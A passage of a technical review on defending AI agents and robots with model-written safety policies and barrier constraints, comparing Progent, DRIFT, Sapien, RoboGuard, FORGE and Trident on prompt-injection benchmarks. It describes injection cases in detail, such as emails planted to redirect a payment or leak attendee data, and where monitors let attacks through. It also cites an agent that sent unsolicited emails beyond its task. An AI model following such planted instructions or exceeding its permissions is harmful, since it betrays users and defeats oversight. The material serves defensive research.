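| The lookup returns the user's Slack name, alice | Permit Slack messages only to alice | No |
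| A recent email contains a planted request to forward the inbox | No change or, if the text fools the model, permission to send email | Yes, if the model proposes it |

Each update after the initial policy takes up to two model calls. In the first, a model is given the request, the list of tools and the agent's latest tool call, but not its result, and decides whether that tool call could make a policy change necessary. If so, a second model call receives the full result and the current policy, and writes a new policy. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether the new policy permits any tool call that the old one didn't. If it permits none, the change takes effect at once. Otherwise, a person or a setting chosen in advance must approve it.

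The rule writer can therefore receive the full text of a tool result. Withholding that text from the first model gives limited protection, because opening an inbox may trigger an update whatever the emails contain, and the call's arguments may include text that the agent copied from an earlier result.

Planted text cannot influence the solver's check, but the solver only tests whether a new policy permits more than the old one. If an attacker supplied a false Slack name, the model might allow messages only to the wrong person. That change would need no approval because it would narrow the policy.

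With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 2.5% with the initial policy alone. They succeeded 1.0% of the time when the model could update the policy and the system approved every expansion. The improvement over the initial policy presumably comes from updates that tightened the rules. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed approval.

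Progent did much worse when *Trident* tested it on 45 new tasks. In 43 of them, part of the plan depends on the same content that carries the attack. With every update approved, attacks succeeded in 7.0 to 41.8% of runs, depending on the model, compared with 12.9 to 68.1% without a defence. Between 5.8 and 11.9% succeeded without the user seeing a request that showed the attacker's call, so even a careful reviewer would have missed them. Some of the rules were probably broad enough to cover the attacker's target without naming it.

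*Trident* is a rival design that fills in templates prepared beforehand and bans models from writing rules in response to what the agent reads. But its test puts the planted text where a rule writer that reads tool results is most exposed.

### Judging departures from a plan

*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the model a smaller decision to make during the task. Before the agent starts, a planner reads the user's request and writes the shortest sequence of tool calls that should complete it, with conditions on each call's parameters. If the user asks for a flight from Paris to London, the conditions fix both cities. A planted instruction to book a flight from London to New York then fails, even though it uses the same booking tool.

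If the agent proposes a call outside the sequence, a model classifies the tool by what it does:

- **Reads data:** DRIFT permits the call.
- **Changes data, or acts on an outside party, such as by sending an email:** another model judges whether the agent is still working towards the user's request. If so, DRIFT adds the call to the plan. If not, it asks the user, which the tests counted as a refusal.

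The judging model's prompt contains the original sequence, the sequence so far and the user's request, but no tool results. Planted text can therefore influence the judge only by misleading the agent into proposing different calls. A list of tool names leaves little room for hidden instructions, but it also gives the judge little evidence. Suppose the user has asked the agent to carry out the tasks in a colleague's email, and the agent proposes a payment. The judge's prompt would contain the same tool names and the same request whether the colleague or an attacker had asked for the payment.

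Permitting every reading tool can also expose private data. Fetching a web page changes nothing on the user's side, but the address the agent requests can contain that data, and the site's owner can see it.

DRIFT's last component reads each tool result and looks for instructions that conflict with the user's request, which a separate program then masks before the agent sees them. This component has to read untrusted text directly. Li, Liu and colleagues measured what each part contributed on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024:

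| Components in use | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 30.7% |
| Fixed plan with parameter conditions | 43.2% | 2.1% |
| The same, plus judging departures | 58.5% | 5.4% |
| The same, plus masking instructions | 57.3% | 1.4% |

Judging departures from the fixed plan recovered three-quarters of the tasks lost to it, but also let through two and a half times as many attacks. Masking more than offset that increase, and attacks designed to get past masking raised the final attack success rate only to about 2%.

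On six AgentDojo tasks whose real instructions are in outside data, the agent's completion rate fell from 25.7% without a defence to 17.8% with DRIFT. *AgentDyn* has 60 similar tasks, in which the agent must replan and needs helpful third-party instructions, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. Li, Wen and colleagues report that DRIFT lost much of its usefulness there because it depends heavily on its initial plan. Progent's performance also fell sharply, which they attribute to the difficulty of writing accurate rules for larger sets of tools. The DRIFT and *AgentDyn* papers share a lead author, so bias against DRIFT is unlikely to explain its result.

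### A gap filled from a named source

Sapien's generator decides in advance where outside text may affect the rules. Suppose a user asks the agent to do the tasks on a to-do list at a given web address. The initial policy permits one call, to fetch that page, followed by a marked gap. The rest happens in four steps:

1. The agent fetches the page, and Sapien stores the text.
2. The agent asks Sapien to fill the gap.
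3. A short function, written along with the original policy, turns the stored text into a new instruction to do the listed tasks.
4. The generator writes rules for that instruction, and Sapien inserts them into the gap.

If the two items on the list are forwarding an Acme invoice to accounting and emailing Alice a summary of some notes, the new rules permit at most two calls that change anything, each with a fixed recipient. Filling a gap took 74 to 196 seconds per task, depending on the model.

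Here the only untrusted text the rule writer reads is the content of the source the user named. It never reads the emails that the agent later searches for the invoice. In Progent, by contrast, a model decides during the task which results may affect the rules.

Tiffany and colleagues argue that this preserves policy integrity, because a user who delegates to a list has in effect made the list part of the request. Anyone who can edit the list could add a malicious task without tricking a model. The argument works well for a private list that only the user can edit, but it is weaker for a shared page or a long email thread, where the user may trust one author but the generator receives everyone's text.

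The security test assumes the worst case for any gap an attacker could influence, so it doesn't measure how often planted text in a named source would mislead the generator.

### Why a robot's rule writer has to look around

RoboGuard does almost the opposite. Its rule writer reads a map built from camera and laser data but not the user's request. It needs the map to write rules such as the one against driving to ground_21, which exists only because a person was standing there. A software agent's allowlist contains what the task needs, and much of that can be worked out from the request. But a robot's constraints mostly describe hazards, and a request to find somewhere to sit doesn't mention the drill or the person in the way.

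Designers can still limit the form in which the model receives information about the robot's surroundings. RoboGuard's map consists of names, coordinates and links, which leave less room for planted instructions than the raw camera images that CORE's model reads. But a missing or false name still produces a wrong rule. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues acknowledge that a severely compromised map would lead RoboGuard to write incorrect specifications. They note that robot perception is noisy and open to deliberate attack, and leave the problem of protecting it to other work.

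Naming a source in advance, as Sapien does, wouldn't solve this. A software agent can take its instructions from one page and hide the rest of the web from the rule writer, but a robot in a corridor needs rules about anyone who enters the corridor.

### Mistakes that isolation can't prevent

Isolation keeps an attacker's text away from the generator, but the generator can still misinterpret the text it is supposed to read. If a user asks an agent to "handle my inbox", Sapien writes a broad policy that may permit harmful calls. If the user names the wrong file to delete, the policy permits deleting it.

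An attacker can't cause this kind of mistake but may be able to exploit it. If a policy allows access to a whole folder when the task needs only one file, an attacker who expects this can direct the agent to another file in that folder without influencing the policy.

Isolation also causes some errors, such as Sapien's mismatched hotel name, because the generator can't check its assumptions against the data. Tiffany and colleagues suggest detecting ambiguous requests and asking the user to clarify before writing the policy. This could work for "handle my inbox", which is vague as written. But if the inbox contains messages from two Bobs, the generator can't tell that "reply to Bob" is ambiguous, because it isn't allowed to read the inbox.

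## Whether a model-written constraint leaves the guarantee standing

Isolation stops an attacker from tampering with the rules, but the generator can still write wrong ones, and so can a model that lists the hazards in a kitchen. Splitting a filter's guarantee into two claims makes it clearer what the filter still guarantees when the rules are wrong.

The first claim, enforcement, is that the system stays inside the enforced set C. For a robot, C is a set of positions and speeds, and the invariance theorem proves the claim if the theorem's assumptions hold. For a software agent, C is the set of tool-call sequences the policy permits, and the claim holds if every call passes through a working monitor. The second claim, faithfulness, is that C lies inside the truly safe set S. The theorem doesn't prove this, because S doesn't appear in the filter's equations.

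Harm happens only outside S. If C lies inside S, the system can't leave S without also leaving C. Harm therefore requires at least one of two failures, and its probability can't exceed the sum of theirs:

P(harm) ≤ P(C is not inside S) + P(the system leaves C)

Suppose a model writes a faulty constraint in 10% of scenes and enforcement fails in 0.1% of runs. The probability of harm is then at most 10.1%. Making enforcement ten times more reliable lowers this limit only to 10.01%, while halving the rate of faulty constraints lowers it to 5.1%. In CORE's simulations, too, most failures came from wrong or late constraints, and none came from the quadratic program that enforced them.

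The second term covers everything the theorem assumes, such as an accurate model of the physics, strong enough brakes and a correct estimate of the robot's position. For a software agent, it covers bugs in the monitor and any way to bypass it.

### A radius fifteen centimetres too small

Take the robot that accepts velocity commands, with h = |x − c|² − R² for each obstacle. Suppose a hot stove needs a clearance of 0.45 metres but the model writes R = 0.30. When the robot is 0.45 metres from the centre, h = 0.2025 − 0.09 = 0.1125, which is well above zero. With a gain of 1 per second, the filter permits an approach speed of

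v = αh/(2d) = 0.1125/0.90 = 0.125 metres per second

The robot can therefore cross the true boundary at up to 12.5 centimetres per second while the filter works perfectly. Changing the gain doesn't prevent this. If the robot heads straight for the centre as fast as the filter allows, the results are:

| Gain (per second) | Speed at the true boundary | Distance past it after three seconds |
|---|---|---|
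| 0.25 | 0.03 m/s | 7 cm |
| 1 | 0.125 m/s | 14 cm |
| 4 | 0.5 m/s | 15 cm |

A lower gain only delays the breach. It wouldn't appear in the filter's log, because h stays positive throughout. This robot never leaves C, so the filter's ability to steer a robot back into C doesn't help.

An error in the other direction is much less serious. If the model had written 0.60 metres, the robot would have stayed clear of the danger but lost 15 centimetres of usable floor on each side of the stove.

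### Ten constraints in every scene

If the model never mentions the stove, no constraint covers it. In the robot-arm tests by Brunke and colleagues, GPT-4o found 99% of the necessary constraints with separate prompts and 78% with a single prompt. But a scene is fully covered only if the model finds every constraint that scene needs.

Suppose every scene needs ten constraints and the model misses each one independently. It would find all ten in about 90% of scenes at 99% recall (0.99¹⁰) and in about 8% at 78% recall (0.78¹⁰). To find all ten in 99% of scenes, it would need a recall of about 99.9%.

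Real misses are unlikely to be independent. If they cluster in a few difficult scenes, fewer scenes are affected, but each affected scene lacks more constraints. At 99% recall, the share of scenes missing at least one constraint could range from 1%, if the model always misses all ten constraints together, to 10%, if it never misses two in the same scene. At 78% recall, the share is at least 22% however the misses are distributed.

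The same arithmetic applies to the precision of an allowlist, where a wrong entry lets an attacker in. If each of ten entries has a 1% chance of being too broad, about one list in ten contains such an entry.

A gap doesn't always lead to harm, because the robot may never go near the hazard that the constraint omits. For example, a filter might allow a robot to carry water over a laptop, but the operator may never have a reason to do that. The sum above is therefore a pessimistic estimate for ordinary use. It is less pessimistic when the system is under attack, because an attacker will look for the gap and steer the robot or agent into it.

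### What the designers promise

Most designers acknowledge the split, though they word their guarantees differently. Ravichandran and colleagues state formally that RoboGuard's filter always returns a safe plan, whatever the planner proposes. They define safe "as determined by the safety specifications", which are the formulas the model wrote. If the model writes no formulas, every plan counts as safe.

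The formal guarantee can be a poor measure of actual harm. In the tests, more attacks got through when the model wrote formulas without giving reasons, even though the guarantee still held.

The guarantee also depends on the formulas matching what the designer meant by safe. That is still a weaker condition than C lying inside S. If the designer doesn't know that a certain floor gets slippery, they could approve a formula that matches their intentions exactly and the robot could still fall.

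Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, draw the line more sharply. Their monitor, FORGE, enforces policies written in Datalog, a logic language in which rules derive new facts from known ones. One rule reads:

Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a)

This rule blocks an action if it sends something outside the organisation, depends on untrusted text and carries secret data. FORGE records which messages and tool results each action could depend on, so the rule can check the second and third conditions however many steps the data has passed through. In a small test, an agent whose prompt told it not to leak data sent secret merger plans to an attacker in all five runs, but in none when this kind of rule was enforced.

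The guarantee holds only if FORGE intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect and the recorded facts are accurate. Palumbo and colleagues also assume that the policy faithfully represents what the user wants. Their guarantee does not cover unsafe actions that the policy permits.

Palumbo and colleagues allow a language model to translate a policy from ordinary language into Datalog, but state that the translation carries no formal guarantee. The model may omit a clause, invent a rule or misstate a condition. In the rule above, adding a fourth condition that the recipient must be a stranger would let the agent send secrets to a known competitor. The researchers therefore want two checks before anyone deploys the policy: that every requirement has a rule (recall), and that every rule comes from a requirement (precision).

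FORGE criticises Conseca for having a model write a new policy for each task, since nothing formally guarantees that the policy matches the user's security requirements. FORGE avoids this by fixing its policy before the agent starts, but the policy then does not adapt to new tasks. The paper describes verified generation of task-specific policies as an open problem.

Their own tests give some idea of that price. On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent and a defence that repeats the user's request after tool results, three setups compare as follows:

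| Additional protection | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Allowlist of tools chosen by a model for each task | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| Fixed FORGE policy that tracks where data came from | 62.5% | 0.9% |

The fixed policy stopped more attacks but also blocked more legitimate work. The two policies differ in much more than who wrote them, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of letting a model write the rules. It does suggest that a stronger guarantee about enforcement can make a system considerably less useful.

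### Treating a wrong constraint as a disturbance

Du and Chan are more pessimistic about formal guarantees in language-driven control but optimistic about filters, which they write "cap the realized impact of any LLM error regardless of its origin". This is true when the model proposes a bad action and the filter's constraint did not come from the model, but not when the error is in the constraint itself, because the filter then enforces the wrong safe set, as in the stove example.

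Du and Chan sort control systems by the role of the language model. If the model produces something offline and engineers verify it before use, the guarantee can be as strong as in classical control. If the model adjusts settings or constraints while the system runs, they list the stability of the underlying controller as the guarantee that still holds. If the model chooses the actions itself, little of the guarantee remains.

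Most of the robot designs described so far belong in the middle group. A controller can be stable and still unsafe, for example when it carries a cup of water smoothly over a laptop. Verification before use doesn't fully solve the problem either. Engineers can verify a model-written program against a specification, but if the model wrote the specification, they have nothing comparable to check it against.

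Du and Chan also propose treating the model's errors as disturbances that the controller must withstand, like gusts of wind. They write each setting the model chooses as the ideal value plus an error, θ = θ* + δ. For the stove, θ* is 0.45 metres and δ is −0.15 metres. If engineers could show that the model underestimates a radius by more than 0.15 metres only 1% of the time, they could add 0.15 metres to every radius, and the chance that any one circle is too small would be at most 1%.

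But Du and Chan acknowledge that nobody can yet bound these errors reliably, since a model's output can sound confident when it is wrong. Omissions are even harder to handle, because if the output leaves out the stove, there is no radius to enlarge.

### Whether the arrangement is circular

If people don't trust a language model to act, it seems odd to trust one to write the rules for acting. Tiffany and colleagues concede that their design "may seem circular". They reply that Sapien's generator never reads the data an attacker could alter, and that writing one policy is a narrower job than carrying out a long task.

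The first reply is convincing for prompt injection, given the assumptions about tool documentation and genuine requests. Even if the agent and the generator are copies of the same model, planted text reaches only the agent. The reply doesn't cover ordinary misunderstandings, which can happen without an attacker.

The second reply is plausible because many failures begin midway through a task. Tiffany and colleagues cite a web-browsing agent that got a "not found" message when it searched for something, then collected the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails. A policy written from the original request, even by the same model, would probably have left out the email tool, because the model would not yet have seen the "not found" message.

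How often the generator makes mistakes is a separate, empirical question. In Sapien's tests, needlessly loose rules let through roughly 0.1% of all attacks in AgentDojo and 5% in Toolathlon. Most of the other successful attacks depended on meaning that code can't evaluate.

C can therefore extend beyond S even when the generator makes no mistakes. Tiffany and colleagues expect Sapien to improve as models do, but a better generator still can't write a rule that the language can't express. The count of loose rules may still understate how much the generator matters, since some models' policies blocked many more of the Toolathlon attacks than others did. Some of that difference could be chance, because there were so few attacks per model.

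These rates are also per attack, not per policy. AgentDojo's 97 tasks face about ten attacks each on average, and with Gemini 3.8 Flash about 63 of the 949 attacks succeeded. Those successes could all come from a few very loose policies, or each could come from a different task. The blocking rate alone therefore doesn't determine the first term of the sum, which is the share of policies with any dangerous gap.

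### Trusting one text instead of every action

The alternative to a written policy is often a model that judges each action as the agent proposes it. For example, if that model misjudged 1% of actions, independently, a 50-action task would have about a 40% chance of at least one mistake. A model that writes a policy has one opportunity to make a mistake per policy, or perhaps ten if the policy has ten rules, and ordinary code then applies the rules the same way every time.

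Before the agent acts, people or programs can also read a written policy, test it and compare it with the policies for similar tasks. If something goes wrong, investigators can see whether the policy permitted the harmful action or the monitor failed to block it. A judge's scattered decisions are much harder to examine.

These advantages depend on somebody using them. Tiffany and colleagues present it as a strength that Sapien works without people writing or auditing policies. In that mode, nobody inspects the policy even though they could, so the user relies on the generator as fully as on the monitor, which makes the generator part of the trusted computing base.

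Relying on one written rule makes a mistake more damaging, because a faulty rule permits every payment that fits it. A judge that wrongly approves one payment may still reject the next. Attackers can also exploit a fixed rule more easily. Attacks on RoboGuard succeeded more often when the attacker could read the map, the formulas and the model's reasons.

### When the same model drafts and acts

In every Sapien and RoboGuard test, and in ClawGuard, the same model wrote the policy and carried out the task. This is convenient, but it makes the filter a weaker check on the model's own misunderstandings.

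Suppose a user asks an agent to delete "the old report", meaning last year's, and the model interprets this as the oldest file in the folder. The agent proposes deleting the wrong file, and a policy based on the same reading permits it. Now suppose the agent and the policy generator each misread 2% of requests. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 0.04% of requests, but if they always misread the same requests in the same way, both are wrong on 2% and the policy catches none of these errors.

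Sapien also shows the agent the finished policy and the generator's reasons for it. This helps the agent plan, but it can pass on a misreading the agent wouldn't have made itself. Using a different model as the generator would help only to the extent that the two models misread different requests.

Sapien's security test assumes a hijacked agent, so it can't measure how often an honest agent and its generator make the same mistake.

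### People also write wrong specifications

Hand-written constraints can be wrong too. *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018), a paper on drones, attributes many system failures to the difficulty of specifying requirements correctly, completely and without contradictions, rather than to implementation errors. The sum above applies whether a person or a model wrote C, and so does Palumbo and colleagues' assumption that the policy is faithful.

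The objection shows that a model's constraints should be compared with those people would actually supply, not with perfect ones. In both CORE's simulated tests and the AgentSpec driving tests, the models' constraints did worse than those of people who had studied the situation. But in a home that no expert has visited, the realistic alternative may be a filter that only avoids obstacles, and CORE did far better than such a filter.

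Errors also accumulate differently in fixed and generated constraints. Engineers write a fixed constraint once and use it thousands of times, so a fault in it can cause harm repeatedly, but correcting it benefits every later run. A model that writes a new policy for each task and gets 5% of them wrong would produce about 50 faulty policies in 1,000 tasks, possibly each with a different fault. Correcting one doesn't help with later tasks unless engineers can trace the fault to a general cause, such as the prompt.

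### What aviation expects of a safety monitor

Aircraft engineers have a standard for this kind of arrangement, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), published by the standards organisation ASTM. It sets out how to use a component that designers can't certify by the usual methods, and gives machine learning as one example. Such a component is called the complex function. A safety monitor watches the complex function or the aircraft and, if necessary, hands control to a simpler recovery function. The standard's first worked example is a ground collision avoidance system like the one that saved the F-16 pilot, in which the pilot is the complex function.

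ASTM requires the monitor, the recovery function and the switch between them to be "assured", meaning that there is sufficient evidence that the developers met an acceptable level of rigour. The required level depends on how dangerous a failure would be. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues describe the revision of the standard in *ASTM F3269*. They explain that the monitor must meet whatever level the complex function's job demands, even the highest.

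*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) explains that the arrangement is meant to place a more trustworthy monitor over a less trustworthy function. If both have the same level of assurance, either the monitor is too weak or the function needed the expensive evidence that the monitor was supposed to make unnecessary. The paper also calls for assurance that no failure of a machine-learning component can cause the monitor to fail.

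ASTM requires designers to define, during design, the limits that keep the aircraft in a safe state. The limits may change in flight, for example as the terrain changes, but ASTM warns that moving limits can be imprecise and may need an extra margin. Designers must also identify the conditions in which both a monitor and a recovery function are available, and use the system only in those conditions.

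The standard was meant for aircraft and doesn't discuss constraints written by language models. Applied to the designs here, it would classify the model's output as unassured data, which the monitor may not use directly. An assured component must first check the data's range and its consistency with other measurements. Those checks could reject a radius of minus three metres, but they would probably accept 0.30 metres for the stove, since that is a reasonable radius for many objects.

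A designer could try to certify the model itself as part of the monitor, but Du and Chan consider existing methods for verifying neural networks computationally infeasible at the scale of a language model. The alternative is to keep the most important limits where the model cannot change them. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this for software agents with an operating-system layer whose checks stay outside anything the language model reads.

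## Letting the model tighten but never loosen limits set by people

Suppose people fix a set K of permitted actions before deployment, and a language model then writes a further constraint M for each task. If the filter lets an action through only when both permit it, the enforced set is their intersection:

C = K ∩ M

Every action that runs is then in K, whatever the model wrote. This argument assumes only that the filter works and that the model can't edit K.

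K has to be broad enough for every task, so it gives the least protection against the hazards that M is meant to cover. If K is a fixed allowlist that includes the payment tool, that tool stays available while the agent summarizes an inbox, and M is the only barrier between a hijacked agent and the account. Similarly, if people give a robot arm only collision rules, M alone stops it from holding water above a laptop.

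In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe a system that turns each request into a short-lived certificate, which can only remove permissions from an organisation's fixed policy. They state two separate guarantees. The agent stays within the fixed policy even if the certificate is wrong, but it stays within the user's request only if the certificate matches that request and the system correctly predicts what each call will do. In 306 trials with three models, the system carried out no unsafe calls, but it accepted unsafe calls as unexecuted drafts at rates of 9 to 27%. A stricter version eliminated these drafts but completed substantially less useful work.

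### When a human-written policy isn't an outer limit

Progent also lets organisations, developers and users write fixed "generic" policies by hand. Shi and colleagues apply the generic policy first, and use the model-written one only for calls that the generic policy neither permits nor forbids. This gives different results from an intersection:

| Generic policy | Model-written policy | Intersection | Progent |
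|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids the call | Permits it | Blocked | Blocked |
| Doesn't mention the call | Permits it | Blocked | Runs |
| Permits the call | Forbids it | Blocked | Runs |

The model therefore can't override people's explicit prohibitions, but it can allow calls that people haven't permitted. Shi and colleagues state that the combined policy never permits more than the generic one, but under their published algorithm it does whenever the model permits a call that the generic policy doesn't mention. In their AgentDojo tests, the generic policy permitted harmless reading tools and forbade nothing, so the model's rules alone determined who could receive money.

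### The caterer's invoice

*Trident*, published in November 2026, builds an outer limit into a software agent. In its main example, a user's manager, Jane, has forwarded an email from a caterer with an invoice and some requests about a team event. The user asks the agent to do what the email asks, pay from the team account and tell Jane when it is done. An attacker has added two lines to the email. One gives a new bank account for the payment, and the other asks the recipient to send the attendee list, including dietary and access needs, to an outside address.

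An administrator writes the root policy before deployment, and neither the user nor any model can change it. In the example, it lets the agent exchange email with colleagues and with vendors on file, pay up to $5,000 to any of three vendors, manage the user's calendar and share files within the company. Because the policy covers every office task, it would also let the agent share the attendee list with the whole company or pay a vendor twice.

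The policy generator then uses the user's request, the root policy and the tool definitions to write two narrower policies. It never reads the email. One policy, the task ceiling, permits one payment, and replies to Jane and one vendor contact. The other, the initial policy, permits only reading Jane's email and replying to her, because the request doesn't identify the caterer.

To permit the payment later, Trident uses templates, which are rules that the administrator also writes in advance but leaves with a blank to fill in. One template permits a single payment of at most $5,000 to an account θ, if θ comes from a vendor record on file. The policy generator may select this template and narrow it, for example by lowering the cap to $2,500 if the user mentions that limit. It can't write a new template or widen an existing one. When the agent looks up the caterer, Panera, in the vendor records,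 the reference monitor fills in Panera's account, and the rule expires after one successful payment.

The policies then treat four possible calls as follows:

| Proposed call | Root policy | Task policies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the invoice to Panera's account on file | Permits | Permit | Runs |
| Pay the account given in the email | Forbids | Not needed | Blocked |
| Send the attendee list to the outside address | Forbids | Not needed | Blocked |
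| Pay Panera again, for a damage fee | Permits | Forbid | The user decides |

Text planted in the email could still redirect the payment to one of the other two vendors. It could also raise the amount to anything up to $5,000, because there is no trusted record of what the caterer is owed. The root policy permits those payments too.

### Checking the drafts and granting exceptions

Before the agent reads any outside data, a solver checks that each policy fits inside the broader one. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P permits in any order, and L(P) is the set of call sequences it permits, the solver checks that

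A(P_initial) ⊆ A(P_ceiling) ⊆ A(P_root)

L(P_initial) ⊆ L(P_ceiling) ⊆ L(P_root)

The second line matters because a policy can permit two calls but only in one order. For instance, the initial policy permits reading Jane's email and then replying to her, but not replying first. The solver also checks that a template produces a rule within the task ceiling whichever account fills its gap.

Each policy is an automaton, so the solver can step through the narrower and broader policies together. At each step, it searches for a call that the narrower policy permits and the broader one forbids. If the policy generator drafted a policy allowing payments of up to $6,000, and the broader policy forbade a payment of $5,500, the solver could return that payment as a counterexample. The generator then has a limited number of attempts to repair the draft. If they all fail, the monitor installs a default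 policy that has already passed the checks, or stops the task.

These checks catch any draft that goes beyond the root policy, but they can't detect that a ceiling permits two payments when the user wanted one, because both payments fit inside the root policy.

If the agent proposes a call that the root policy permits but the task policies don't, the user sees the exact call, with untrusted content marked, and can approve it once. The user can also request a new rule, such as one that permits further payments to the same vendor. The policy generator drafts it, the solver checks it against the root policy, and the user confirms the final text. A model can therefore help loosen the task policies at the user's request, but the root policy still applies.

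If every value in a call comes from a trusted source, the monitor approves the call on the user's behalf without asking. This exception weakens the task ceiling because it leaves the root policy as the only binding limit on those calls.

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) applies a limit of this kind to whoever grants exceptions. An approver can let a blocked call through once, but only within a mandate that people wrote beforehand, such as a list of recipients the approver may authorise. The approver can be a person, a fixed rule or another language model, so the mandate also limits the damage from a model that approves too readily.

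### What Trident's theorem guarantees

Theorem 1 in *Trident* states that at every step t,

Enabled(P_t) ⊆ E_t ⊆ A(P_root)

Enabled(P_t) is the set of calls the task policy permits at that moment. E_t is the set of calls authorised so far by the initial policy, by any permitted way of filling the selected templates, or by a rule the user has confirmed. Under the theorem, every call that runs also satisfies the root policy, including calls the user approves individually, so the root policy plays the role of K.

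Trident's designers checked their proof about a mathematical model of the monitor in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. They also verified selected parts of the monitor's Python code, but leave verifying the whole program to future work.

The theorem holds however the language models behave, provided that every tool call passes through the monitor, tools accurately declare what they read and change, the solver is right when it finds no counterexample, and nobody tampers with the root policy or the approval screen. It doesn't show that the root policy is good. The designers wrote their root policies by hand and warn that such policies may contain gaps. They suggest that a language model could help administrators write them, but this would put unverified model output into K unless someone checked it first.

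A second theorem limits how far untrusted text can steer the agent. The planning model receives only hidden references to the text and short answers from fixed lists. The monitor counts these in bits against two budgets, β and σ, so an attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) courses of action. The main tests set both budgets too high to have any effect, so the results below reflect the policies, the users' approvals and the hiding of the text from the planning model.

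### Results on tasks that depend on outside data

The main tests used ReplanInject, the set of 45 tasks on which Progent did badly. Each task has two attacker goals, and each goal comes in four styles of planted text. With Trident, agents completed 54 to 74% of tasks under attack, depending on the model. The designers ran all the rival defences on two of their four models:

| Defence | Tasks completed under attack, GPT-4.1 | Same, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Successful attacks, GPT-4.1 | Same, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
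|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 58.9% | 68.1% | 12.9% |
| CaMeL | 9.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FIDES | 5.1% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| FIDES with user approvals | 36.6% | 75.2% | 6.5% | 6.0% |
| Progent | 35.4% | 55.7% | 33.1% | 7.0% |
| Trident | 54.2% | 64.4% | 4.1% | 3.4% |

The attack figures assume that the user approves every request. If the user instead rejects every request that shows the attacker's call, no attack on these tasks succeeds against Trident with any of the four models. This means that no attack succeeded through the monitor's automatic approvals alone. The real rate would lie between these two cases, depending on how carefully users read the requests.

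CaMeL has a model write a program from the user's request before reading any data, which rarely works when the plan depends on that data. FIDES hides untrusted values from the planning model. In tests with Claude Sonnet 4.5 where users could approve calls, FIDES completed more tasks than Trident but requested approval more often (1.46 times per attacked run, compared with 1.18). With at most one approval per run, Trident completed slightly more tasks (57.3%, compared with 54.7%). FIDES's formal guarantee doesn't cover calls the user approves, whereas Trident still requires those calls to satisfy the root policy.

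Across the four models, Trident asked for approval 0.91 to 1.25 times per attacked run. Only 6 to 9% of these requests showed the attacker's call, and most of the others were for actions the task needed. The model-written policies were therefore often too narrow, and users had to approve actions that the policies should have allowed.

Most failed tasks had little to do with the limits. Of the 48 failed runs whose records the designers read, only one failed because the agent needed hidden text. In 45, a model made a mistake, such as choosing the wrong record, or stopped too early.

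A broad K can let attacks through. Of 909 AgentDojo attacks with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the only one that succeeded told the model to visit a web page. The root policy let every task in that setting visit web pages, so the user never saw a request.

The detailed root policies made little difference to average rates of task completion and successful attacks. In a single run of the benchmark with GPT-4.1, the designers replaced them with generic rules that permitted all reading and required a task policy or an approval for every change. Task completion under attack fell from 54.2% to 52.5%, and successful attacks rose from 4.1% to 5.8% when the user approved everything. A detailed root policy mainly helps by limiting harm in the worst case, when the task policies are wrong and the user approves a harmful call.

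The designers avoided the newest models because developers train them to resist the kinds of planted text in these benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every AgentDojo attack without a defence. The results therefore measure how well Trident protects an agent that an attacker can fool, but not how often attackers would fool a current one.

### When two limits on a robot conflict

A robot's filter can form the same intersection by putting human-written and model-written barrier conditions into one quadratic program. In Feng and colleagues' navigation system, the collision rules are fixed and the language model can only add to them. In Chen and Chandra's AlphaAdj, the model's caution score can likewise lower the gain from its cap but never raise it above the cap.

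Conflicts are more serious for robots than for software agents. If K and M have nothing in common, an agent's monitor refuses every call and the agent usually just stops. A moving robot needs a command at every instant, even when no command meets all its barrier conditions. *Hierarchical Relaxation of Safety-critical Controllers* (2023) addresses this case by relaxing the conditions in order of priority. For a filter with model-written constraints, the simplest version relaxes only those:

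minimise |u − u_cmd|² + w·δ²

subject to dh_K/dt ≥ −α(h_K), dh_M/dt ≥ −α(h_M) − δ, and δ ≥ 0

Here h_K is the human-written barrier function, h_M is the model's, and δ is how far the filter relaxes the model's condition. The weight w penalizes this relaxation. Since δ can be as large as necessary, the program has a solution whenever the human-written condition alone can be satisfied. Engineers can study that condition before deployment because they already know h_K.

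This program may relax the model's condition slightly even when there is no conflict, if doing so keeps the robot closer to its commanded input. Arnström and Garofalo (2025), in *Prioritized Constraints in Optimization-Based Control*, avoid this by working in two steps. The controller first finds the inputs in K that violate M the least, and then picks the best of those for the task. They call this set the prioritised intersection and prove three properties:

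- It always lies inside K.
- It equals the ordinary intersection if K and M are compatible.
- It is empty only if K is empty.

In the earlier example, a robot is midway between two hazards. One barrier condition pushes it right at 0.11 metres per second, and the other pushes it left. If a person specified the left hazard and the model added the right one, this method moves the robot right. It slowly approaches a point 0.60 metres from the left hazard and 0.40 metres from the right one, which is 20 centimetres inside the model's limit. This is correct if the model exaggerated the danger, but not if the right hazard is a hot stove.

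A constraint's author is therefore a poor guide to its importance. A person's rule about keeping off a carpet shouldn't override a model's warning about a child. Arnström and Garofalo instead rank constraints by their consequences. For a simulated car, the steering's mechanical limit comes first, followed by limits on tyre slip, the edges of the road, and three obstacles of differing importance. Changing the order of the obstacles changed the car's path, and the program resolved the conflicts within the controller's 10-millisecond cycle. A designer could reserve the top level for a few hard limits written by people and rank all other constraints by the harm they prevent.

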